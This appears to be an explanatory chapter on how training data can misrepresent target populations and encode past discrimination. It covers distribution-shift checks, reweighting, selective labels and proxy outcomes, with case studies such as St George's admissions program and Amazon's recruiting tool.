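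Nobody can show that a dataset is representative without first defining the target population. Delseny and colleagues point out that no sample can be shown to match a population whose distribution is unknown. Engineers who certify vehicles start by writing down the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Delseny and colleagues conclude that if engineers cannot describe this domain fully, they must restrict the system's use.

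When a system informs decisions about people, its data should often be compared with the people it will assess rather than with the general public. For a hiring tool, those are the people who will apply, who may be younger or better qualified than the area's residents. But if an employer's reputation or advertising has discouraged one group from applying, data that match past applicants will reproduce that group's absence.

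A dataset can also match one population and fail to serve another. Many developers train cancer detectors on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 images of skin lesions from Austria and Australia. Morales-Forero and colleagues report that it has about 20 images of lighter skin for every one of darker skin, close to the 22:1 ratio they cite for the source population, so the collection may represent that population accurately. They trained five models on it and tested them on 165 images from Bogotá, Colombia, of which 58 showed darker skin.

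One of the models, ResNet-50, found 89% of the malignant lesions on lighter skin and 79% of those on darker skin, a difference that could be due to chance. When it flagged a lesion as malignant, it was right 90% of the time for lighter skin but only 48% for darker skin. This second gap probably makes the model look worse than it is, because false alarms make up a larger share of flags when a disease is rarer. The published rates imply that about a third of the lesions on darker skin were malignant, compared with about three-quarters or more on lighter skin.

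### What can change between training and use

Let x stand for a person's features and y for the outcome a model predicts. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each combination of the two. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) defines distribution shift as a difference between this distribution in training and in use:

p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y)

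The joint distribution is the product of two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

The first part, p(x), describes who appears. The second, p(y|x), gives the probability of each outcome for someone with features x. Researchers call a change in p(x) alone covariate shift and a change in p(y|x) concept shift.

Suppose a bank launches a phone app and younger people start applying for loans. If a 25-year-old with a given income and debt is as likely to repay as before, only p(x) has changed. If a recession then makes people with the same income and debt more likely to default, p(y|x) has changed. A hospital that followed the pneumonia model's asthma rule would itself have changed p(y|x), by sending home patients with asthma who used to get intensive care.

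A change in p(x) does not change the correct prediction for each person, but it can lower a model's average accuracy because more cases may come from groups the model learned little about. After a change in p(y|x), even a model that had learned the old relationship perfectly gives wrong predictions. Real shifts nearly always combine different kinds in unknown proportions, according to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*.

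### Comparison with census or registry figures

The simplest check is to sort the training records and the target population into the same categories and compare each category's share. Gondara, Arbour and colleagues build language models for British Columbia's cancer registry. In *Bridging AI Innovation and Healthcare Needs* (2025), they recommend comparing training data with population figures for sex, age, ethnicity, other illnesses, smoking and anything else known to matter for the task.

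Banks often summarise such a comparison with the population stability index (PSI). They use it to find out whether current customers still resemble those on whom they built a credit-scoring model. If q is a category's share of the training data and p its share of the target population, then

PSI = sum over all categories of (p − q) × ln(p/q),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Each term is zero when the two shares are equal and positive otherwise. The table works through an invented example with three age bands; its last column comes into use later, for weighting.

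| Age | Share of training data (q) | Share of population (p) | (p − q) × ln(p/q) | p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 70% | 50% | 0.067 | 0.71 |
| 40 to 64 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 1.5 |
| 65 and over | 10% | 20% | 0.069 | 2.0 |

The terms add up to about 0.18. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. So the change in the example counts as small, even though the data contain only half as many people over 65 as they should.

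du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give further reasons for caution. The PSI becomes infinite if a category is empty on one side only. The rule of thumb also ignores the sample size and the number of categories, both of which affect how large the index gets by chance. If 100 people come at random from a perfectly matching population and fall into ten equally common bands, the PSI averages about 0.09.

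They suggest the overlap as a measure that is easier to explain. It adds up the smaller of the two shares in each category, which gives 50% + 20% + 10% = 80% in the age example. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) uses the total variation distance, which is 100% minus the overlap. Here it is 20%, so a fifth of the records would have to move to another age band for the data to match the population.

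### Tests that compare two samples

Developers often have no census of the target population, only a sample of recent cases from the place where they will use the system. Some difference between this sample and the training data will be due to chance. A two-sample test estimates how often two samples from the same population would differ by at least as much as these do.

The chi-squared test does this for counts in categories. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits a numerical feature such as age. It compares the share of each sample at or below each age and takes the largest difference. In the age example, the cumulative shares for the three bands are 70%, 90% and 100% in the training data and 50%, 80% and 100% in the population, so the largest difference is 20 percentage points.

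These tests show whether a difference is likely to be real, not whether it matters. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank whose customers were 50% men when it built its model and are 50.5% men now. With 100,000 customers in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a probability of only 0.15% that chance would produce such a difference, although few bankers would care about it. With small samples, the tests can miss a large difference. If each sample had 30 people, even a fall from 70% to 50% in the share under 40 would not be statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. A test result therefore needs a measure of the difference's size beside it, such as the overlap.

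A real difference in the data may not reflect a difference in the people. In another of du Pisanie and colleagues' examples, a credit model treats customers with more than two recent credit enquiries as risky. A new lender then runs enquiries on everyone for marketing. Every customer's count rises by one, so the data shift, but nobody has become less likely to repay.

Tests on single features can also miss changes in how features combine, and they have little meaning for the individual pixels of an X-ray. For such data, *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes methods that compare whole records. One is maximum mean discrepancy, which tests whether records are more similar to others in their own sample than to records in the other sample. Another is to train a classifier.

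### A classifier that tells training data from deployment data

If a program can learn to tell which records come from training and which from the place of use, the two sets must differ. The check has three steps:

1. Combine equal numbers of records from the two sources and label each record with its source.
2. Train a classifier on part of the combined data to predict the source from the features.
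3. Measure its accuracy on the remaining records. Guessing would give 50%, so a score clearly above that indicates a shift.

In the age example, the best strategy using only age is to guess "training" for everyone under 40 and "deployment" for everyone else. This is right for 70% of the training records and 50% of the deployment records, or 60% overall.

The classifier can also help explain the shift. *Failing Loudly* (2018) recommends showing users the records that the classifier most confidently assigns to deployment. If they are mostly older patients, the developers know whom to recruit. The difference may instead be trivial, such as a new date format. That can push the classifier's accuracy close to 100% without affecting the model's predictions. The scanner number also looked like an administrative detail, but the cancer model relied on it.

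### Counting combinations of traits

Suppose the developers in the age example collect new data and now have 1,000 records that match the population by age. Women make up half of the records and half of the population. For simplicity, assume they also make up half of each age band in the population.

| | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the data | 300 | 200 | 0 | 500 |
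| Men in the data | 200 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| Women (or men) needed to match | 250 | 150 | 100 | 500 |

The PSI is zero for both age and sex, so checking each trait separately shows a perfect match, even though the data contain no older women. *The Global Representativeness Index* points out that quotas for individual groups do not ensure that combinations of traits are represented proportionally.

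Asudeh and colleagues count the records for every combination of the chosen traits. They set a minimum, usually about 30, and call a combination uncovered if it has fewer records. If older women are uncovered, so are older widowed women and older women in any particular region, and listing all of these would make the main gap harder to see. They therefore report only the broadest uncovered groups, those that become covered if any one trait is dropped. In the table, "women aged 65 and over" is such a group, because "women" and "people aged 65 and over" each have enough records.

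The number of combinations grows quickly as traits are added. Two sexes, three age bands, five ethnic groups and ten regions make 300 combinations, so 1,000 records average about three per combination. Asudeh and colleagues prove that in the worst case the list of broadest uncovered groups grows exponentially with the number of traits. They developed methods that search for these groups without counting every combination, and a method that picks new records so that each fills several gaps at once. But people still have to choose the traits and rule out combinations that hardly exist, such as teenagers with graduate degrees.

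The minimum of 30 comes from survey practice and is low for testing a model. If a model is right for 21 of 30 people (70%), the margin of error is about 16 points either way. No fixed number guarantees that a model can learn a group's pattern, because some patterns take far more examples to learn than others.

### Importance weights

When a group has too few records, developers can collect more or give greater weight to those they have. An importance weight is the ratio of a group's share of the target population to its share of the data:

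w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

In the original age example, each record from someone under 40 counts as 0.71 of a record, each from someone aged 40 to 64 as 1.5, and each from someone aged 65 or over as 2. The weighted totals for the three groups are then 500, 300 and 200, which match the population's proportions. Developers can use the weights in training, so that errors on older people count for more, or in testing, to estimate accuracy in the target population. If only p(x) has changed, they can estimate the average error in use by taking the weighted average of the errors on a test set drawn from the same source as the training data.

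Weighting has a cost, because the result depends heavily on a few records. Statisticians express this as the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The weights in the example add up to 1,000, and their squares add up to 700 × 0.51 + 200 × 2.25 + 100 × 4, or about 1,207, so the effective size is 1,000,000 / 1,207 ≈ 828. An average from the weighted data is about as uncertain as one from 828 records that already had the right proportions. The effective size shrinks further when the data are more lopsided. Wiesbrock's tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs could recover the German figure of 90.7% by weighting, but the effective size of the 1,000 images would be only about 455.

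When the data has many features, developers can get the weights from the classifier described above. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of records from both sources and gives a record a probability π of coming from deployment, the record's weight is π / (1 − π). For someone aged 65 or over in the example, π is 20 / (10 + 20) = 2/3 and the weight is 2, as before. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) recommends checking that these probabilities are accurate and that the two sources overlap. Among records given a probability of 70%, for example, about 70% should come from deployment.

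Survey weights can change a model's test score. In *Survey-aware Machine Learning* (2026), Oh, Zheng and colleagues trained two models, one with survey weights and one without, to predict diabetes from a US health survey that deliberately includes extra older adults and members of minority groups. Both had an AUC of 0.782 on the unweighted test data. When the test data were weighted, the model trained with weights scored 0.830 and the other scored 0.809, though the margins of error overlapped. The weighted scores estimate how well each model ranks people in the US population, while 0.782 describes the survey's unusual mix of people, so the higher scores do not mean that either model had improved.

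Reweighting cannot correct for a group that is missing from the data. If the data should include 100 older women but has none, their weight would be 100 divided by zero, which is undefined. Giving more weight to older men or younger women instead assumes that features relate to outcomes in the same way for older women. If the data had five older women, each would get a weight of 20, and one wrong label would count as 20.

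### What these checks cannot see

All these methods compare only recorded traits. A dataset can match the population by age and sex while containing only people who live near a large hospital, and these methods will miss this if nobody recorded where they live. HAM10000 does not record skin type, so developers cannot directly compare results for lighter and darker skin within the collection. Morales-Forero and colleagues needed new images labelled with skin type. Random selection from the whole target population gives some protection because it tends to balance unrecorded traits, but found data lack that protection.

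Representativeness is harder to measure for images and text because their raw values do not correspond to meaningful traits. Delseny and colleagues consider this easier for breast scans, which all show the same part of the body under controlled conditions, than for video of an open road. They conclude that developers can detect some unrepresentative image datasets but cannot guarantee in advance that a dataset is representative.

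The checks also examine only x. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) notes that without outcomes from the place of use, we can identify only covariate shift. Suppose inflation doubles the rate of default in every age band while the bank's customers stay the same. The PSI is zero, the classifier does no better than guessing, and every weight is 1, but the model now predicts half the true risk.

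In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, a model predicts that 5% of a bank's 100 new customers will default within a year, and the bank has to wait the full 12 months to check that figure. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest that developers of high-risk systems first run them in shadow mode, in which the system makes predictions but nobody acts on them. Developers can then compare predictions with outcomes before the system affects anyone, although for a loan or a slow disease this may take years.

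## How does past discrimination get into a model?

A dataset can match the target population on every recorded trait and still record unfair treatment of the people in it. A model trained on such data may repeat that treatment, even if nobody intends it and the developers exclude race and sex from its inputs. The unfairness can come from the labels, the features, or gaps that earlier decisions left in the records.

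### Labels that record past decisions

Suppose an employer trains a model on 10,000 past applications. Half the applicants in each of two groups, A and B, were qualified. Recruiters accepted 80% of the qualified applicants in group A, 60% of those in group B, and no unqualified applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Qualified | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted | 3,200 | 600 |
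| Qualified but rejected | 800 | 400 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 30% |

A model that copies the recruiters perfectly scores 100% on held-out decisions and selects 40% of group A and 30% of group B. Its true positive rate is 100% in both groups when calculated from the recorded labels, but 80% in A and 60% in B when calculated from who was actually qualified. A better model that picked out every qualified applicant would differ from 1,200 of the 10,000 recorded decisions and score 88%, so a developer choosing by test score would pick the model that discriminates.

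The selection rates differ, with an impact ratio of 30 / 40 = 0.75. But the same gap would appear if the recruiters had been fair and fewer people in group B had been qualified. The employer can't tell from its records which is true, because they contain decisions and no separate measure of who was qualified.

Models rarely reproduce past decisions perfectly, and an imperfect copy can be fairer or much less fair than the original. Suppose a model has data on each applicant's group and whether they are qualified, but nothing that explains why recruiters turned down some qualified people. It will estimate an 80% chance of acceptance for qualified applicants in group A and 60% for those in group B. If the employer accepts everyone above 50%, all 5,000 qualified applicants get in and the gap disappears. If the employer has only 3,000 places and fills them in ranked order, group B gets none, because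 4,000 people in group A rank above everyone in group B.

St George's Hospital Medical School in London automated its own past decisions in this way. *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes how a member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote a program to choose which applicants to interview. He studied how the selection panel made its choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection. Franglen wrote the rules himself instead of having an algorithm learn them, but he judged the program as developers judge a trained model, by how well it matched past decisions.

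The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth. The program gave women and people from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview regardless of their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race.

Collier (2020) describes the discovery first-hand in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*. A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school adopted it and seen nothing wrong. In 1984 a junior administrator, William Evans, raised concerns, and his manager told him to keep them confidential. In November 1986 Collier, a senior lecturer, happened to pass Evans's office while Evans was using the program, which gave better applicants lower scores. Collier asked him to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19, which would have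 led to an interview. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37, which would have led to a rejection.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality. The Commission published its findings on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to *St. George's Medical School* (1988) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

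The figures for admitted students did not reveal the discrimination. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. According to the editorial, such percentages mean little unless the make-up of the applicants is known, and nobody had recorded it. The Commission therefore recommended adding a question about race to the application form.

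### A measurable outcome in place of the one that matters

Developers can avoid copying human judgements by training a model to predict a later outcome, such as illness or job performance. But these outcomes are hard to measure, so developers often use a proxy outcome, a measurable stand-in. If the proxy understates one group's needs or abilities, a model that predicts the proxy accurately will understate them too.

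The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients with complex health needs for programmes offering extra nursing and appointments. The developers trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, rather than their health needs, and left race out of the inputs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

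At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, costs the next year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A tester who compared predicted costs with actual costs, even separately by race, would have found little wrong.

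The fault arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely causes, including poverty, which makes it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted costs correctly would rate a Black patient as healthier than an equally ill White patient.

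Outside researchers usually see only an algorithm's outputs. Obermeyer's team also had its inputs, the label it was built to predict, and the patients' diagnoses and laboratory results. They found the fault by comparing the scores with these records instead of with costs. To estimate its effect, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

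They then trained three models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only the label. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
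| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each of the three models was best at finding what its label measured, so the choice between them depends on the programme's purpose. A hospital that wanted only to identify its most expensive patients could defend the model trained on total cost. For a programme meant to help the sickest patients, total cost was the worst of the three labels.

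Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They did not change the other inputs or the training method.

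Other proxies carry a similar risk. Obermeyer and colleagues mention policing models that predict recorded crime, which depends partly on where police look, and hiring models that predict supervisors' ratings.

### Outcomes known only for the people selected

An employer that distrusts its old hiring decisions might train a model on job performance instead, but it has performance records only for the people it hired. *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, 2020) describes a product called Pymetrics that scored applicants by comparing their results in a set of games with those of an employer's top performers. Those top performers could not include anyone the employer had wrongly rejected.

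Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses it as a difference between two probabilities. The developer wants

P(Y = 1 | X),

the chance of outcome Y for anyone with features X. The data can show only

P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1),

the chance of that outcome among people with features X whom someone selected (D = 1). The two are equal if the selection depended only on X and chance. Often it did not, because the person deciding saw something that nobody recorded.

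Bail is the standard example. A defendant kept in jail cannot miss a court date, so, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, past bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk tools are meant to predict. In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants with identical records, 50 have relatives in court who will help them return. If everyone were released, five of these 50 would miss their hearing, as would 25 of the other 50. The judge notices the relatives and releases only the defendants who have them. Five miss their hearing, so the data show a risk of 10%. If a court used a model trained on this data and released all 100, 30 would miss their hearing.

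Selective labels can also make a group look better because judges treated it worse. Suppose two identical groups each have 100 defendants, half of them with relatives present. Judges release everyone in group A, but only those with relatives present in group B. In the resulting data, 30% of group A and 10% of group B miss their hearing. A model trained on these outcomes would favour group B. Testers therefore cannot work out the direction of a model's bias just from knowing which group suffered discrimination.

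In group B, the 50 people in jail might all have returned to court if released, or might all have failed to, so the true risk could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. More data of the same kind would not narrow that range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single estimate by assuming that the recorded features account for any link between selection and outcome, and that every kind of person has some chance of selection. The first assumption fails here because nobody recorded the relatives, and no one could tell that from the data alone.

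*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling in some of the missing labels with the experts' own judgement where they are very confident. This is sensible if the experts are right, but if recruiters confidently rejected good applicants from one group, the method would put their prejudice back into the labels.

The problem also affects testing, because the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples from hiring, credit, medical testing, child welfare and policing. According to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), child welfare records show whether a child later went into foster care only for the cases that staff chose to investigate. The pneumonia data had a related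 fault, because intensive care had already changed the outcome for patients with asthma.

### Why deleting the group column does not help

Removing race or sex from a model's inputs, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, does not change the labels, and the remaining features may also reflect past discrimination. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of a parole model that uses a person's number of previous offences, which can reflect racial bias in policing. Removing every feature affected by such bias might leave nothing to predict with.

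The remaining features may also reveal the group. A proxy feature does this without naming the group, as surname and birthplace did at St George's. A learning algorithm can use proxy features without being programmed to, because if recruiters favoured group A, any feature more common in group A helps to predict their decisions.

In the hiring example, let π be the probability that a qualified applicant belongs to group A, judging by the inputs that remain. If the recruiters' decisions about qualified people depended only on group and chance, the best prediction of acceptance is

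60% + 20% × π.

Deleting the column works if the remaining inputs reveal nothing about group. π is then 80% for every qualified applicant, since 4,000 of the 5,000 are in group A. They all get a score of 76%, and the recruiters' preference no longer affects the ranking.

Now suppose the data include each applicant's neighbourhood. Of the qualified applicants, 4,000 live in the north of the city, where 95% are in group A, and 1,000 live in the south, where 20% are. The model scores northerners at 60% + 20% × 0.95 = 79% and southerners at 64%. An employer that fills 3,000 places with the highest scorers will choose only northerners, and only about 150 places will go to group B. If the employer chose at random among all the qualified applicants, about 600 would. The 200 qualified members of group A who live in the south also miss out, even though the recruiters were not biased against them.

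### How much a written application reveals

One neighbourhood code is a fairly weak clue, but a written application contains hundreds. Developers usually prepare text for a model by using a language model to turn it into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The embedding preserves most of the clues. Developers can feed it into a simpler model, but the individual numbers have no obvious meaning that a person could check.

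Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured the effect on 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as correct and added a known bias, raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of b points each, for values of b from 0 to 2.5. They turned the résumés, essays, transcripts and letters of recommendation into about 1,000 numbers per applicant, left out gender, and trained models to predict the biased scores.

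A model could predict applicants' gender almost perfectly from the embeddings, with an AUC of 99.6%, where guessing would give 50%. With embeddings from a second model, the AUC was 98.2%. The AUC for predicting race among applicants from the United States was 91.9%.

To measure bias, Isley and colleagues made male and female versions of each application by changing names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender. A model's bias is the average score of the male versions minus that of the female versions. They proved that

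model's bias = baseline bias + label bias × how strongly the inputs reveal the group.

In symbols, this is

bias(ν) = bias(μ) + (E[B | m] − E[B | f]) × E[π(X_m) − π(X_f)].

- bias(ν) is the bias of a model that predicts the biased scores as well as its inputs allow.
- bias(μ), the baseline, is the bias the model would have if it had learned from the correct scores.
- B is the error added to a score, and E[B | m] − E[B | f] is the average error for men minus the average for women. Here men gain b and women lose b, so the difference is 2b.
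- π is the probability that an applicant is male, judging by the inputs, and X_m and X_f are the male and female versions of an application. The last term is the average change in π between the two. It is 0 if the inputs reveal nothing about the change and 1 if they reveal it completely.

For these applications the last term was 0.91 and the baseline was −0.64, a slight preference for women. With b = 1, the formula gives −0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18 points in favour of men. With b = 2.5, it gives 3.91 points, on a scale where most applicants scored between 10 and 17. The biases Isley and colleagues measured in their trained models were close to these predictions.

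Because the two terms are multiplied together, they add no bias if the labels are fair or if the inputs contain no information about gender. The formula assumes that the error in a label depends only on the applicant's group. Real prejudice is probably less uniform. For example, it might fall mainly on women with children.

When the researchers simulated admitting the top 20% by predicted score, the share of women among those admitted fell steeply as b rose and was close to zero at b = 2.5. The average correct score of those admitted also fell, because men with lower correct scores displaced women with higher ones.

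Hiding names and making pronouns neutral before creating the embeddings removed only some of the information about gender. A model could still predict gender with an AUC of 81.3%. A model that uses these embeddings has no bias by the measure above, because the male and female versions of the text become identical. But it can still learn the recruiters' preference from subtler differences in how men and women write or what they have done. A matched-pair test that changes only names and pronouns would miss this.

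### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon had the same difficulty with a tool for rating job applicants. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the tool based on interviews with five people familiar with it. A team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 and built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men, and used about 50,000 terms from them.

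By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but could not be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone.

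Many people conclude that the models learned from biased hiring decisions. A shortage of women among the applicants would not explain the penalty by itself. If an employer accepts equally qualified men and women at the same rate, a model trained on its decisions should not learn to penalise women, even if they are only a fifth of applicants. Something must have linked the word "women's" to worse labels, but Dastin does not say exactly what the labels were.

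Isley and colleagues offer another possible link. Suppose Amazon's recruiters judged everyone fairly and valued a kind of experience that the models' inputs did not capture. If male applicants had that experience more often, the word "women's" would help predict its absence, and the models would penalise the word even though the labels were fair. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias.

For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, Isley and colleagues show that the bias is

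s₁ × α₁ + s₂ × α₂ + …,

where s is the average change in a feature between the female and male versions of an application and α is the feature's weight. Nothing in this formula requires the labels to be unfair. A feature causes bias whenever it changes with gender and has some weight in the prediction, unless other features happen to cancel it out.

In the admissions data, the model favored women even without any added label bias, with a baseline of −0.64. This bias nearly vanished when the researchers gave the model more information about applicants, including their past academic performance. Admissions officers' scores also showed no significant gender gap among applicants with similar qualifications, so the model's bias probably came from missing information.

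Nobody has tested this explanation on Amazon's data, but some of Dastin's details fit it. The models gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants shared, and they often recommended unqualified people, so they seem to have captured ability poorly. Biased labels could also have contributed. Missing information would have to be added and biased labels corrected, and neither repair would fix the other problem. Under either explanation, a qualified woman would have received a lower rating for mentioning a women's chess club.

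### Choosing inputs instead of removing them

Isley and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by working with the admissions officers to define 396 measures based on what the officers said they were looking for, such as grades in particular courses, years of work experience and the strength of a recommendation. They used a language model to extract these measures from each application. Models trained on these measures showed almost no bias at any value of b, and the measures predicted gender with an AUC of only 61.7%. In the simulated admissions, these models also chose the students with the highest correct scores.

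Adding the embeddings back made the models better at predicting the biased scores and worse at predicting the correct ones. This contradicts the usual assumption that more inputs can only help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) reached a similar conclusion and re-examined the choice of inputs in the health-cost case. When the labels are biased, extra information may mainly help a model reproduce the bias, which will improve its score on a held-out test with the same labels.

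Using only relevant inputs does not protect against every kind of label bias. In a further experiment, Isley and colleagues raised the scores of applicants who had studied business, economics or engineering, most of whom were men, and lowered everyone else's. Degree subject is legitimate to consider, so it was among the 396 measures, and the models learned to give it too much weight. They still treated the male and female versions of an application alike. But as the added advantage grew, the correct scores of the applicants they chose fell, eventually below those of applicants chosen by the models trained on embeddings.

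## Which does more harm: missing groups or biased labels?

Suppose a model works badly for a group that makes up a small share of the training data and whose labels may be unfair. The developers can collect more records or correct the existing labels, and both cost money. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the two problems in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* by deliberately creating each one. Biased labels did far more damage in most of their tests.

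### Deleting records and flipping labels

They used seven datasets. Five are tables: US census data on income (Adult) and employment (Folktables), criminal records (Compas), local crime rates (Crime) and German bank loans (German). The other two are medical images: chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and photographs of skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k). For each dataset, they chose a disadvantaged group and a positive label, such as an income above $50,000. For the medical images, a positive label means the patient has the condition, since a diagnosis leads to care.

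They then damaged the training and validation data by either deleting 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's records or flipping the same share of its positive labels to negative. They left the test set unchanged and trained each model ten times. Their main measure was the gap between the two groups' true positive rates (advantaged minus disadvantaged). The table shows the average gap for logistic regression on the tabular data and for neural networks on the images.

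| Data and disadvantaged group | Original data | 80% of group deleted | Whole group deleted | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, women | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Adult, unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Compas, African Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Crime, communities classed as not White | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
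| Folktables, people who are not White | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| German, people aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| NIH X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, very dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Deleting 80% of the women's records from the Adult data barely changed the gap. Flipping 20% of the women's positive labels widened it to 0.21, as much as deleting all their records did. Only 11.4% of the women had a positive label, meaning they earned over $50,000, so the flips changed 2.3% of women's records. In the X-ray data, flipping all the positive labels cut the true positive rate for women from 44% to 3%.

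The gap can also stay small when both groups are harmed. In the Compas data, where a positive label means that a defendant did not reoffend, flipping every label slightly narrowed the gap, but the true positive rate fell from 68% to 7% for African American defendants and from 85% to 22% for White defendants. A second type of model, a support vector classifier, correctly identified no positives in either group, so its gap was zero.

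### Why proxy features make biased labels worse

A model cannot confine the effect of false labels to one group unless its inputs reveal who belongs to that group. Ceccon and colleagues left the group column out of the inputs and trained a second model to predict the group from the remaining inputs. The AUC was 0.93 for gender in the Adult data and above 0.99 for gender in the X-rays, but only 0.68 for race in Folktables.

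Flipping all the positive labels for women in the Adult data cut women's true positive rate from 53% to 5%, while men's fell only from 61% to 60%. In Folktables, where proxies are weak, the rate fell from 79% to 66% for people who are not White and from 83% to 75% for White people.

A small example shows why. Suppose 60% of people with certain features have a positive outcome, whichever group they belong to. Group B makes up 30% of them, and a fifth of its positive labels are wrongly negative. If the inputs reveal the group, the model learns a chance of 60% for group A and 60% × 0.8 = 48% for group B. With a threshold of 50%, it accepts everyone in A and rejects everyone in B. If the inputs reveal nothing about the group, the model learns the same chance for everyone:

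60% × (1 − 0.3 × 0.2) = 56.4%.

It then accepts both groups. Isley and colleagues' formula for the admissions data has the same structure. It multiplies label bias by how strongly the inputs reveal the group.

Ceccon and colleagues tested this by removing the features most closely correlated with gender from the Adult data, one at a time. As gender became harder to predict, flipped labels widened the gap less.

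### Can leaving a group out do less harm?

If the developers in the example leave group B out, the model learns only from group A and gives group B a 60% chance, which is correct. The model gives group B a 48% chance if they include the group with its false labels.

More generally, let p_A and p_B be the true chances of a positive outcome for people in the two groups who have the same features, and let f be the share of B's positive labels that are wrongly negative. If a model learns its training data perfectly and can identify the group, its error for group B is

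- f × p_B if the data include group B, and
- |p_A − p_B| if they leave it out.

With p_B at 60% and f at 20%, leaving the group out is better when the two groups' true chances differ by less than 12 percentage points.

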